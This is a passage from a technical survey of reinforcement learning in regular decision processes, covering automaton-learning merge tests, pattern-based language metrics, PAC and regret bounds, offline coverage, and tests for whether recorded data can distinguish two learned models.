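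To see how the test works in the T-maze, suppose the corridor has length 10 and the recorded agent always walked east, then turned north or south with equal probability. Each episode has 11 moves after the initial observation. There are four actions, four observations and two rewards, 0 and 1. The first two candidates are the two signs, 011 for a goal in the north and 110 for one in the south. After 011, the agent walks along the corridor, turns north and receives a reward of 1 in half of the episodes. This sequence never occurs after 110, so the distance between the two candidates is 0.5.

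With δ = 0.05 and 500 episodes for each sign, the threshold is about 0.42, and the algorithm correctly keeps the signs apart. With 300 episodes for each sign, the threshold is about 0.54, so the algorithm merges them, and the learned automaton loses the sign in the first step. A merge is therefore not proof that two histories have the same future, since there may have been too few episodes to detect a difference.

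The test also assumes that the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions, depends on the history only through the automaton state. Suppose the recorded agent turned north whenever its first corridor step had taken unusually long. If the observations recorded the length of that step, the algorithm would find different futures after slow and fast first steps. It would then assign these histories to different states, even though the environment treats them alike.

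Rare candidates have suffix sets that are too small for a reliable test, so a variant called ADACT-H-A sends any candidate below a threshold share of the episodes to a "side state" without testing it. The side state handles all such cases until the end of the episode. Its predictions may be wrong, but the variant sets the threshold low enough that these cases can reduce the expected return by only a small, chosen amount. ADACT-H-A also takes an upper limit on the number of states and reports failure if it exceeds that limit.

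### Comparing patterns instead of exact futures

The prefix distance becomes tiny if the future contains irrelevant randomness. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by changing the T-maze slightly so that each corridor cell gives a meaningless observation, either 101 or 111, at random.

The corridor of length 10 now has 512 equally likely sequences of corridor observations, and each can end in a turn north or south. Any exact future has a probability of at most about 0.001, so the prefix distance between the two signs falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. Each additional cell halves this distance. With 500 episodes for each sign, most possible futures occur once or not at all, so this test can no longer distinguish the signs, even though they matter as much as before.

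The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all futures that share a relevant feature. After 011, half of the episodes contain a turn north with a reward of 1, whatever the agent saw in the corridor, while after 110 none do. The difference in probability is 0.5 for a corridor of any length.

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, so "all futures that contain a turn north with a reward of 1" is a language. Given a collection 𝒳 of such languages, the language metric is

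L(P₁, P₂) = max over all X in 𝒳 of | P₁(X) − P₂(X) |,

where P(X) is the total probability of the futures in X. The prefix distance is the special case in which each language contains all futures with one particular beginning. At the other extreme, 𝒳 could contain every possible set of futures. The metric would then detect any difference that exists, but nobody could estimate so many probabilities accurately.

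Deb and colleagues choose collections between these extremes, in two dimensions. The first is how much of a single step a pattern describes.

| Level | Example of a pattern that occurs at some point |
|---|---|
| One component | The agent turns north |
| Up to two components | The agent turns north and earns 1 |
| Up to three components | The agent turns north, observes 010 and earns 1 |

The second dimension is how many such patterns must occur in sequence. For example, a language can contain all futures in which the robot fetches coffee and later enters the office.

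The merge test stays the same except for its threshold, which now depends on the number of patterns:

√( 2 · log( 2·|𝒳| / δ ) / m ).

The noisy T-maze has five observations, which gives 49 patterns with one or two components. By the older test's count, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ possible futures of 11 steps. With 500 episodes for each sign and δ = 0.05, the new threshold is about 0.17, well below the difference of 0.5. Just over 60 episodes for each sign would be enough if the recorded frequencies matched the true probabilities, compared with almost 100 million for exact futures.

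Patterns that are too simple can fail to distinguish two states. In this maze, the agent guesses which way to turn, so after either sign it turns north in half of the episodes and earns a reward of 1 in half of them. Patterns with one component therefore have the same probabilities in both states, and the learner would join the two states. Only the combination of a turn and its reward separates them. The learner would need sequences of two patterns to distinguish a future in which coffee always comes before the office from one in which it always comes after, because patterns within a single step don't capture order.

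The agent's behavior also affects which patterns are enough to tell states apart. In the earlier, 2024 version of their work, Deb and colleagues consider an agent that moves through the corridor at random. By the middle of the corridor, the agent has already seen the sign at the start, and it may walk back and see that sign again. The pattern "observation 110 occurs at some point" then separates the two states, because its probability is 0 after the other sign and approaches 1 after 110 if the episode is long enough. Any exact path back to the start is far less likely. Deb and colleagues give its probability from six cells away as 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

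The designer therefore has to choose a collection of patterns before knowing the automaton. The guarantee holds only if every pair of distinct states differs in the probability of at least one pattern. A larger collection makes this more likely, but it also raises the threshold and takes longer to check. The noisy T-maze has 89 patterns of up to three components, which form nearly 8,000 ordered pairs.

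Deb and colleagues also tried to make the older test more efficient without changing what it compares. They store the counts in a Count-Min-Sketch, a compact table with several rows of counters. In each row, a random rule assigns every future to a counter, so different futures may share one. The estimated count for a future is the lowest value among its counters, which can be too high but never too low. This uses much less memory, but the test must still go through all the recorded futures and still has the problem with irrelevant randomness.

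### Results on five small tasks

Deb and colleagues compared both methods with FlexFringe on five tasks. FlexFringe can learn probabilistic automata directly, using heuristics that make it fast but remove the guarantees. Corridor is the grid with enemies described earlier. T-maze is the original version, without random observations in the corridor. Cookie is a simplified version of the cookie world, with four rooms. Cheese is a maze with 10 cells that produce only 6 different observations. In Mini-hall, the agent can face four directions in each of three rooms, which gives 12 situations but only 6 different observations. In Cheese and Mini-hall, the agent's position resets after it reaches the goal.

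The table shows the average reward over 100 episodes and the number of automaton states. The maximum reward is 4 in the T-maze and 1 in the other tasks. The language metric used patterns with up to three components in a single step.

| Task | Steps | FlexFringe | Exact futures with a sketch | Language metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 1.0 with 11 states | 1.0 with 11 states | 1.0 with 11 states |
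| T-maze | 5 | 0.0 with 29 states | 4.0 with 104 states | 4.0 with 18 states |
| Cookie | 9 | 1.0 with 220 states | 1.0 with 116 states | 1.0 with 91 states |
| Cheese | 6 | 0.69 with 669 states | 0.40 with 1,158 states | 0.87 with 1,178 states |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 0.33 with 897 states | no result within 1,800 seconds | 0.86 with 6,098 states |

The language metric earned at least as much reward as the other methods in every task. The number of states alone is a poor measure, as the T-maze results show. FlexFringe found more states there than the language metric did, but it failed to separate the two signs in a way that let the agent choose the correct turn. Deb and colleagues attribute this to its heuristics, which are designed to fit the traces and give no special weight to differences that affect the reward.

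The advantages in size and speed are less consistent than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, the language metric's automata were smaller than those of both other methods in every task except Mini-hall, but in Cheese they were the largest of the three. The text also says the method was faster than FlexFringe in every task except the T-maze, but in Mini-hall it took 29.9 seconds and FlexFringe took 25.8.

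Both claims match the results of the 2024 version, in which Deb and colleagues used only patterns with one component. In that version, the method earned 0.81 with 326 states in Cheese and 0.91 with 5,134 states in Mini-hall. The later version, with its finer patterns, had more states in both tasks, a higher reward in Cheese and a lower one in Mini-hall. More patterns give the test more chances to find a difference, which may have caused additional splits. The results for the other three tasks are identical in both versions, including running times to the hundredth of a second, so the researchers probably carried them over.

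6,098 states is a large number for Mini-hall, an environment with 12 situations and 15 steps. Some may be necessary, because an agent that does not know where it is has to remember what it has ruled out. But the learner probably also split many states unnecessarily.

Another experiment varied the corridor length in the noisy T-maze, with only 100 episodes per run. With the language metric, the automaton had about two states per step, the fewest possible, and the running time grew linearly. Deb and colleagues found the same trend up to a corridor length of 100. With exact futures, the number of states and the running time grew exponentially, and the 20 runs together took more than 1,800 seconds once episodes were longer than 15 steps.

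This growth is surprising given the published test. With at most 50 episodes for the rarer sign and a corridor of length 10, the test's threshold for exact futures is greater than 1. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the test should have joined all states instead of splitting them. The experiment therefore seems to have used a lower threshold than the proofs require. It shows that patterns work much better than exact futures in practice, but not that the guarantees hold for so few episodes.

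All versions of ADACT-H also create extra states because they build a separate set of states for each step. They never join a history of three steps with one of five, even if both predict the same future. A coffee robot that has not yet fetched coffee would need a new *no coffee* state at every step. FlexFringe can learn automata with loops, which return to the same state at different times, and this is why it overtook the language metric when Deb and colleagues made the episodes in Cheese longer. They leave learning automata with loops to future work.

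## How much data the learning needs

A learner that groups histories needs enough data to reach every automaton state, see every transition and tell the states apart. Ronca and De Giacomo quantify how hard each of these is and use the results to derive a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for their learner. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, they bound the number of steps the learner needs to find a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an expected return within ε of the best possible.

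### What makes an environment expensive

Four quantities describe the automaton. Two are defined for an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and a third, determinism, is defined for any agent.

- The number of states, n, is the size of the smallest automaton that describes the environment.
- Reachability, ρ, is the smallest nonzero probability that the random agent reaches a given automaton state within n steps.
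- Distinguishability, μ, measures how different the states look. For each pair of states, some future differs most in probability between them, and μ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.
- The degree of determinism, η, is the smallest nonzero probability of any observation after any history and action. It is 1 if nothing is left to chance.

In the office door example, the door opens with probability 0.9 after a ring and 0.2 otherwise. A robot with four actions pushes the door a quarter of the time, so the future "push, door opens" has probability 0.225 in one state and 0.05 in the other, a difference of 0.175. With ten actions, the difference would fall to 0.07 for the same door. Distinguishability therefore depends on how often the agent takes the action that reveals the difference.

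The number of steps needed also depends on the number of actions, the highest reward, the discount factor, ε and δ. Ronca and De Giacomo prove that, if a well-known learning problem about noisy parity functions is hard, no algorithm can guarantee a number of steps that is polynomial in the remaining parameters after dropping any of those that describe the environment.

Simple examples show that the amount of data needed depends on most of the parameters. If two actions differ only in the last cell of a corridor with n cells, the agent has to walk the whole corridor to find out which is better, so n matters. If every step also ends the episode with probability one half, only about one episode in a million survives 20 steps, so reachability matters. If the right action depends on what happens after an observation with probability 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of never seeing that observation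 in 1,000 steps, so determinism matters. The dependence on the number of actions, the highest reward and the discount factor is shown using a known result about bandits, where the number of pulls needed to find a nearly best arm grows at least as fast as the number of arms divided by ε².

### Hidden parities

Distinguishability is harder to justify, and only this part of the proof needs the assumption about parity. A parity function returns 1 if the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the positions are the first and the third, 110 gives 1 and 101 gives 0. A learner sees random strings with their answers and has to work out the positions. Linear algebra solves this problem quickly when all the answers are correct, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works when a fixed share of them is wrong at random, and some cryptography relies on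 there being none.

The proof turns this problem into a regular decision process. The agent sees m random bits, one per step, whatever it does. It then chooses one of two actions to guess the parity of the bits in the hidden positions, and the next observation shows that parity, with a fixed probability of being wrong. At each step, the automaton only has to track whether the number of 1s so far in the hidden positions is odd or even, so it needs about 2m states. A random agent reaches each of them easily, and no observation is rare. An algorithm that needed only polynomially many steps in all the parameters except distinguishability would therefore solve the parity problem in polynomial time.

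The published construction needs one repair because it rewards the agent for guessing the true parity, and this reward would reveal the correct answers without any noise. The argument works if the construction instead rewards the agent for matching the noisy observation.

The difficulty appears as a very small μ. After the first bit, the two parities lead to the same random bits and differ only in the final answer. Any particular future with 19 more bits and 20 more actions has a probability of roughly one in a trillion, so the states differ by at most that much. A bound polynomial in 1/μ therefore allows an enormous number of steps and does not contradict the assumption.

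However, this result limits computation more than data, because Ronca and De Giacomo also count computing operations as steps. With 50 bits and 10% wrong answers, 200 episodes would usually be enough to identify the hidden positions, because the correct set of positions would agree with about 180 of the answers and a wrong set with about 100. But a learner that checked every possible set would have to check 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, of them.

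### The bound for a small grid

If the learner knows an upper limit on the number of states, the bound on its expected number of actions is, up to constants and logarithms,

|A|·n·|Σ| / (ρ·η) · ( 1/μ² + n²·|Σ|²·|A|²·R² / ((1 − γ)⁶·ε²) ).

Here n is the known limit, |A| is the number of actions, R is the highest reward, and |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward. The part with 1/μ² is the data needed to tell the states apart, and the rest is the data needed to estimate the probabilities accurately enough to plan.

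Take the grid with enemies, with 5 columns and enemy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 5 columns, with two sets of probabilities |
| Actions | 2 | one for each row |
| Symbols | 20 | 2 rows, 5 columns, enemy or no enemy |
| Reachability | 0.5 | a random choice of row meets the enemy half the time |
| Determinism | 0.2 | the less likely outcome in a cell |
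| Distinguishability | 0.1 | half of the smaller of 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 |

The factor in front is 2 × 10 × 20 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4,000, so telling the states apart takes 4,000 × 100 = 400,000 steps. For an error of 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, the accuracy part is 160,000 / (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) = 1.6 × 10¹³, which brings the number of steps to 4,000 × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶.

According to the proof, these figures are numbers of episodes. An average episode has 10n = 100 actions, but the published formula omits this factor, so the bound on steps should be 100 times as high. With δ = 0.05, including the constants and logarithms raises the 400,000 to about 1.2 billion episodes. On the other hand, the value of 0.1 for distinguishability is only a lower estimate. The exact value for this grid is 0.3, so telling the states apart takes a ninth as much data.

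The accuracy part is so large because the proof assumes the worst case at every stage. Small errors in the model can add up over a long future, so the proof requires every transition probability to be correct to within about 8 × 10⁻⁸. But to choose a row, the agent only needs to know which of the two the enemy is more likely to be in. If the agent knew the automaton, 2,000 random steps would give it about 100 trials of each action in each state. Its estimates would then typically be off by 0.04, so it could easily tell 0.8 from 0.2.

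The bound does prove how the amount of data needed grows with the number of columns. Doubling the columns to 10 multiplies the data needed to tell states apart by 8 and the data needed for accuracy by 128, including the effect of longer episodes. By comparison, the number of complete histories grows from 1,024 to about a million.

The guarantee is far weaker when no limit on the number of states is known. In the analysis, the learner has to keep raising the limit it tries until that limit is about as large as the required sample, and the total number of actions taken grows with the fifth power of the limit. For the 5-column grid, the published bound is then about 10⁷⁹ steps. Knowing even a generous upper limit on the number of states therefore helps, at least in the proof.

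### Recordings that somebody else made

An agent that learns from a fixed set of episodes cannot make up for what the recorded agent never did. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* measures this with a coverage coefficient,

C = max d\*(q, a, o) / d(q, a, o).

Here d is the probability that the recorded agent is in automaton state q at a given step, takes action a and observes o, and d\* is the same probability for an optimal agent. The maximum is over all steps and all combinations of q, a and o. If C is 50, any combination that an optimal agent encounters is at most 50 times rarer in the recordings.

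In the T-maze with a corridor of length 10 and episodes of 11 moves, C is 1 if the recorded agent always took the correct turn, and 2 if it walked east and then guessed. If it chose among the four directions at random throughout, it would have made the 11 correct moves in only one of 4¹¹ episodes, so C is about 4.2 million. If it never turned north, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. For a near-optimal policy, the recordings need to cover only the decisions that an optimal agent would make.

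Cipollone and colleagues give separate bounds for the two stages of RegORL, learning the automaton and learning the policy. H is the length of an episode, and d_min is the smallest nonzero value of d. Constants and logarithms are again left out.

| Goal | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Recover the whole automaton | √H / (d_min · μ) |
| Recover the parts that matter for an error of ε | H^1.5 · n · \|A\| · \|O\| · C / (ε · μ) |
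| Learn the policy once the automaton is known | H³ · n · C / ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, in the worst case | H / μ₁ + H² · C / ε² |

The upper bounds use μ, the distinguishability under the recorded agent's policy, measured by the prefix distance. This distance takes the largest difference over all prefixes of the future. The lower bound uses μ₁, which sums the differences instead.

The lower bound comes from an environment in which the first observation decides whether the agent faces a hidden parity or a two-armed bandit. The parity's hidden positions form a code about as long as the episode, and μ₁ limits how much each episode reveals about that code. The bandit gives the term that depends on C and ε. With too few episodes, any algorithm fails with probability at least 1/4, however much computing power it has. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the data needed to learn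 the policy depends on coverage and accuracy, but they still differ by a factor of H·n.

The upper bounds' dependence on 1/μ looks too optimistic. The merge test has a square root in its threshold, so it needs four times as many episodes, not twice as many, to detect a difference half as large. A better test could not avoid this in general, because any test needs on the order of 1/μ² samples to distinguish a state that gives an observation with probability 0.5 from one that gives it with probability 0.5 + μ. For small differences of this kind, 1/μ² is the safer figure, and Ronca and De Giacomo's bound also uses it.

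As in the grid, the bounds are a poor guide to how many episodes the learning actually needs. For the T-maze agent that walked east and guessed, the bound for recovering the relevant parts is nearly 7 billion episodes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and counting only the 24 automaton states this agent visits. The merge test kept the two signs apart with 500 episodes for each. The guarantee also holds only if the recordings separate the states, and Murjani and Patel point out that the recordings alone cannot show whether they do.

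### What patterns change

The language metric compares the probabilities of patterns instead of exact futures. This removes the factor √H from the bound, because the test no longer has to allow for every possible future. The metric also improves μ, which is a larger gain than removing √H.

For an agent that moves randomly through the T-maze, Deb and colleagues put the largest difference between exact futures at 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, from six cells away. That is high, since the probability of any fixed sequence of six moves is about 0.0002 when each move is chosen from four equally likely options. Even with their figure, each further cell halves the difference, so the merge test needs four times as much data. Going from 6 cells to 12 multiplies the requirement by 4,096.

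The pattern "the agent sees the sign 110 at some point" includes every route back, so its difference does not shrink in this way. Longer corridors require longer episodes, but the growth is only quadratic, because a random walk takes on the order of d² steps to cover d cells. In the published version of the work, Deb and colleagues claim a gain that is exponential in episode length for some environments.

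This does not contradict the lower bound. In the T-maze with random observations in the corridor and an agent that guesses at the junction, the differences in probability between the two signs, summed over all complete futures, reach the maximum of 2, but the largest difference for any single future is about 0.001. The states are easy to tell apart in principle, but the test for exact futures wastes most of the evidence. In the parity environment, by contrast, a useful pattern would have to pick out the hidden positions, so the designer would already have to know them.

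### When the automaton is known

An agent that always knows its automaton state does not have to tell states apart, so μ disappears from the bounds. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, study this case for rewards that depend on history in an environment that does not. Their algorithm, QR-Max, builds on R-max and uses the fact that the automaton does not affect how the robot moves:

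P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(u′ | u, s′),

where s is the environment's state and u the automaton state. R-max on the product would learn the effect of each move again for every automaton state. QR-Max learns it once.

The coffee robot has 25 cells, four moves and three machine states, so the product has 300 state-action pairs. If each pair needs 39 trials, the value Trapasso and colleagues used, R-max needs 11,700 trials. QR-Max needs 3,900 trials for the moves and at most 75 observations for the machine, one for each combination of cell and machine state. The guarantee requires far more than 39 trials, though. For an error of 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires transition estimates accurate to about 0.0006, which takes millions of trials per move.

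The experiments tested QR-Max on grid worlds with unreliable moves. QR-Max observes the current machine state but has to discover the machine's transitions, while a variant, QR-MaxRM, receives the whole machine. QRM also receives the whole machine, but learns Q-values without a model of the environment. The table shows the average number of steps over ten runs.

| Task | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-max on the product | QRM |
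|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and a coffee, 10 × 10 | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with obstacles, 12 × 9 | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Two coffee machines of different value, 15 × 15 | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-max, a smaller reduction than the one to two orders of magnitude the paper claims in general. QR-MaxRM needed 12 to 87 times fewer. Training stopped at the first check that found no significant difference from an optimal policy over 10,000 episodes, so some final policies may still have been slightly worse than optimal.

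Other work bounds the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal agent. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study reward machines with random transitions. For T steps in episodes of length H, with O observations and A actions, they prove an upper bound on regret of about √(H·O·A·T) once T is large enough. This matches the lower bound for deterministic reward machines up to a logarithmic factor.

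Suppose the coffee robot has episodes of 20 steps. The simple formula applies from about 2 billion steps, or 100 million episodes. Ignoring constants, the regret is then about 2 million, an average loss of 0.02 per episode. The number of machine states does not appear in the formula. A learner that treated every pair of cell and machine state as a separate state would also have that number under the square root, so 100 machine states would make its bound ten times as large.

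Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, also derive upper and lower bounds for agents that have the reward machine, but for long-run average reward per step. The results rest on different assumptions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Work | The learner has | History affects | The bound counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronca and De Giacomo | restarts and, in the stronger result, a limit on the states | observations and rewards | steps until every later policy is good |
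| Cipollone and colleagues | recorded episodes | observations and rewards | episodes |
| Deb and colleagues | recorded episodes and a set of patterns | observations and rewards | episodes |
| Trapasso and colleagues | the current machine state | rewards only | steps on which the policy is not good enough |
| Lin and Zhang | the reward machine | rewards only | reward lost over episodes |
| Bourel and colleagues | the reward machine | rewards only | reward lost against the best long-run average |

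### The price of not specifying the reward

RegORL allows the fairest comparison between learning the automaton and learning the policy, because both stages use the same kind of recordings. It needs twice as much data as whichever stage needs more. If that stage is learning the policy, not knowing the automaton at most doubles the amount of data. This condition is more likely to hold as the required accuracy rises, because the data needed to learn the policy grows with 1/ε², while the data needed to recover the whole automaton does not depend on ε. The gene-therapy experiment of Corazza and colleagues is consistent with this, since agents that had to learn the automaton ended with almost the same return as agents that had it from the start.

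At the other extreme, the gap in difficulty between learning a machine and writing it by hand isn't bounded by any fixed factor. A designer who knows the hidden positions of a parity can write its machine in a few lines, with two states per bit, but a learner may have to search through exponentially many possibilities. The machine is equally small in both cases, so its size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. The difficulty depends more on how clearly differences in memory show up in what the agent later records.

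Writing the reward by hand also doesn't reduce the data needed if the difficulty lies in the observations. In the enemy grid, the reward is easy to write, since it is 1 for every cell without an enemy. The learner uses the 400,000 steps to learn how the enemies behave, and a designer could avoid them only by specifying that behavior as well.

A designer who cannot write the whole machine can still reduce the amount of data the learner needs. For the coffee robot, the designer could help by stating that three or four states should be enough and by including the pattern "office after coffee" in the merge test. The designer could also have the robot make second deliveries more often than a random agent would, since *no coffee* and *delivered* differ only in the reward for a later delivery.

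## Checking that the data and the learned model can be trusted

More data helps a learner choose between two models only if the models predict different data. Murjani and Patel give an example of two models that never do, using a T-maze with two actions, *wait* and *run*. The agent first sees a sign, left or right with equal probability. Each time it waits after that, it sees left or right at random. If it runs, it reaches the end of the corridor, where it always sees the original sign in the first model and sees left or right at random in the second.

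The first model needs three automaton states, one before the sign, one after left and one after right. The second needs only one. If the recorded agent always waited, both models give every record of n observations the probability (1/2)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the record = odds before · P(record | first model) / P(record | second model),

and the fraction is always 1. Someone who starts with even odds still has even odds after a million episodes. To anyone watching a single learning run, this looks the same as slow learning.

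The recorded agent visited every automaton state, including the two that store the sign, so checking state coverage would not reveal that an action is missing from the data. If the agent waits, sees left, runs and sees left again, the first model gives these observations a probability of 1/2 and the second gives them 1/4, so the odds in favor of the first model double. Ten such episodes multiply the odds by 1,024, but a single episode in which the two signs differ rules out the first model.

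Murjani and Patel call two models observationally equivalent under a policy if both give the same probability to every history the policy can produce. They prove that data from that policy never change the odds between such models, and they verified the proof with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their practical example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner cannot tell from these records, however many there are, whether delays persist into the next period, but a shipment sent straight after a late one would be evidence.

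### A test for two models

Their test, PEC, takes two models and a behaviour policy, and searches for a situation in which the policy's data could separate the models.

1. It starts both automata in their initial states and puts this pair of states in a queue.
2. It takes the next pair from the queue and compares the two models' predictions for each action that the policy can take.
3. If the predictions differ for any of these actions, it stops and reports the pair and the action.
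4. Otherwise, it follows each of these actions and each possible observation to the next pair of states, and adds any new pairs to the queue.
5. If the queue runs out, the models are equivalent under the policy.

The two-action T-maze has only three pairs, and both models make the same prediction for *wait* in each. PEC therefore reports that the models are equivalent for the agent that always waits. If the agent sometimes runs, PEC stops at the pair in which the first model has stored the sign, because the models make different predictions about what the agent will see if it runs. The missing experiment is to run after the sign has appeared.

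Checking pairs of automaton states is enough because a history has the same probability under both models as long as their predictions agree at every step. Comparing complete histories would take far longer, since even two actions and two observations give about 10¹² histories of 20 steps. PEC's running time is proportional to the number of possible state pairs multiplied by the number of actions and the number of observations, and does not depend on episode length. PEC took 4.65 seconds to certify two models with about a million pairs, and 0.007 seconds to find a difference 999 steps away.

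The basic version requires that the policy can take the same set of actions after every history, though their probabilities may differ. The freight planner violates this condition because it never chooses the route straight after a delay. The basic version would treat the deciding shipment as possible and wrongly report that the planner's records can separate the models. Adding a third automaton that tracks which actions the policy currently allows fixes this. It multiplies the computation by the third automaton's number of states, and PEC does not apply if no finite automaton can track those actions. If nobody knows the policy, the user has to infer the possible actions from the records, and will rule out any action too rare to appear in them.

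Learned models bring another difficulty. Two estimates of the same probability almost always differ slightly, so an exact comparison would nearly always report a difference. Murjani and Patel therefore ignore differences up to a tolerance τ. If every estimate is within η of the truth and real differences are at least γ, the test gives the right answer whenever

2η < τ < γ − 2η.

Such a tolerance exists only if η is less than γ/4. In a simulated corridor with γ = 0.5 and 600 episodes per model, the largest error was 0.098, which leaves tolerances between about 0.2 and 0.3. Every tolerance tested in this range gave the right answer. With no tolerance, the test never certified equivalence, and with too much, it certified models that the data could separate. When the agent collected data by acting uniformly at random, it rarely reached the last rooms, so the error rose to 0.19 and no tolerance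 was valid. Users do not normally know γ, so they also have to guess how small a difference could still matter.

### Results in small simulated environments

PEC agreed with a brute-force comparison of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, including 1,200 that they had built to be equivalent. RegORL, the offline learner that merges states step by step, assumes that distinguishability is above zero. Murjani and Patel found that it was exactly zero in three of four environments: the two-action T-maze and small versions of the rotating and cheating bandits. RegORL's guarantee therefore did not hold there for any amount of data. In the fourth environment, a small rotating maze, the assumption held only because the recorded agent reached a single automaton state at each step, so there were no two states to compare.

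Every recorded agent avoided the action that mattered, so three out of four is not an estimate of how often real recordings fail. One agent always waited, one always pulled the same arm, one never pulled a certain arm and one never moved. When the agent sometimes took the missing action, distinguishability became positive in all four environments. But it can still be tiny. In a corridor with seven rooms it was 1/4,096, and it fell by a factor of four with each room. If PEC finds a difference, enough data can eventually separate the models, but the recording may contain far too little.

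An experiment may need more than one new action. Murjani and Patel search for the sequence of actions with the highest expected information gain, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty about which model is right. Choosing one action at a time is unreliable because the first action had an expected gain of exactly zero in all four environments. In the cheating bandit, the agent has to pull arm 1 and then arm 2 before anything changes. Choosing one pull at a time never found this sequence, but searching all sequences of three pulls did. PEC gives the sequence length that such a search needs, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with that length.

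In the four small environments, the designed experiments were no better than uniformly random actions. In three of them, the designed policy was itself uniformly random, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. In the fourth, the rotating bandit, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

Design has a greater advantage over random action in longer corridors, because a random agent must take one particular sequence of d actions to find the difference at the end of a corridor of depth d. The probability of this is about 1 in 2ᵈ. The table shows the evidence for the true model, averaged over ten runs. A value of 1 means that the data multiplied the odds by 10, and a value of 2 means that they multiplied them by 100.

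| Exploration | 5 episodes | 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, depth 2 | 1.51 | 8.49 |
| Random, depth 4 | 0.57 | 3.43 |
| Random, depth 6 | 0.39 | 1.51 |
| Random, depth 8 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Designed, every depth | 3.01 | 15.05 |

At depth 8, the designed experiment gave 50 times as much evidence as random episodes did with 5 episodes, and 38.5 times as much with 25. The first figure is unreliable because the random episodes averaged only 0.06. All 50 of them together multiplied the odds by only about 4, so that average probably comes from one or two lucky episodes.

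PEC also compares only two models that somebody has already written down or learned, which is narrower than the question most users have. A third model might fit the data just as well. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether data identify a single model in a large class. Their evidence comes from a recent preprint that uses simulated data and finite sets of observations. Where they enumerated candidate automata, those automata had at most five states.

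### Predicting new episodes

A learned automaton should first be able to predict episodes the learner has not used. The tester holds back whole episodes, because steps from the same episode share a history, and records the probability the model assigns to each observation and reward. If the model does much worse on these episodes than on its training data, it has probably fitted chance events. If it does badly on both, the model may have too little memory, or the environment may be hard to predict.

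A one-state model is a useful baseline because it has no memory. If a larger automaton predicts no better, there is no evidence that the history matters. With 40 episodes of eight steps, Murjani and Patel found that the data favoured the true automaton over a one-state model by a factor of more than 60 million in every environment. With only two episodes, 7 of 12 runs in the T-maze favoured the one-state model, so memory can look unnecessary in a small sample even when it is needed.

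The tester must also score situations that were absent from the model's training data, because leaving them out makes a model learned from narrow data look better than it is. Murjani and Patel count each of these situations as a pure guess. In their T-maze, the model learned from the always-waiting agent could make predictions for only 16% of the held-out steps, and overall it did no better than a coin toss. This check would have missed the problem if all the held-out episodes had come from the same always-waiting agent.

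Some held-out episodes should also be longer than the training episodes. When Allchin trained a transformer to track whether the number of 1s was even or odd, it was right only 54% of the time on longer sequences, about the same as chance.

### More data and other seeds

Next, the tester can learn the automaton from a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and compare the number of states. Some growth is normal at first, because the learner needs enough data to detect real differences, but the number should then level off. If it keeps rising, the learner may be fitting noise or splitting states that belong together. A constant number doesn't prove that the automaton is large enough. For example, data from the agent that always waits will support only one state, no matter how many episodes it includes.

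The estimated probabilities should also settle as the number of episodes grows. In the rotating maze, Murjani and Patel found an average error of 0.077 with 40 episodes, 0.028 with 160 and 0.0095 with 2,560. The largest single error with 40 episodes was 0.365, and the least-visited combination of state and action had only seven samples. A learned model should therefore be reported with the number of samples used to estimate each probability.

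Comparing estimates from data collected under different policies also helps. If an automaton state is correct, its probabilities do not depend on how the agent behaved earlier. Suppose the office door opens with probability 0.9 if the agent has rung the bell and 0.2 if it has not, but the learner has wrongly merged these histories into one state. Data from an agent that rings half of the time will give an estimate of 0.55 for that state, while data from an agent that rings 90% of the time will give 0.83. Such a gap suggests that the state combines histories that the learner should have kept separate.

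Learning should also give the same result with a different random seed. The five recorded coffee traces left 24 possible sets of transitions among three states, so two runs could easily return different machines. To compare two machines, the tester can run them together, as PEC does but with every action allowed, and look for a sequence on which they disagree. If the environment permits that sequence, at least one machine is wrong. Comparing the diagrams is not enough, because two machines can behave identically with their states numbered differently. The tester should vary the episodes as well as the seed, since a solver may return the same machine whenever it gets the same traces.

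Agreement between runs cannot reveal a gap in the data that they all share. In all four of Murjani and Patel's environments, data from the original policy left the odds between the models unchanged in each of ten runs, so the runs agreed perfectly but gave no evidence about which model was right.

If the memory is a recurrent network, two training runs can produce networks that store the same information but use it differently. Allchin trained five networks on a task in which the sequence had to end in 101, then altered the automaton state stored in each network and checked whether the network's action changed to match. The action changed to match in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 4% to 7% for random alterations of the same size.

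### Searching for a contradiction

If the agent can still act in the environment, it can try to prove the model wrong. The tester picks another machine to compare with the model, such as one from another seed or the best machine with one more state. It then finds the shortest sequence on which the two disagree, and the agent tries to produce that sequence. For the two-state and three-state coffee machines, the sequence is *coffee, office, coffee, office*.

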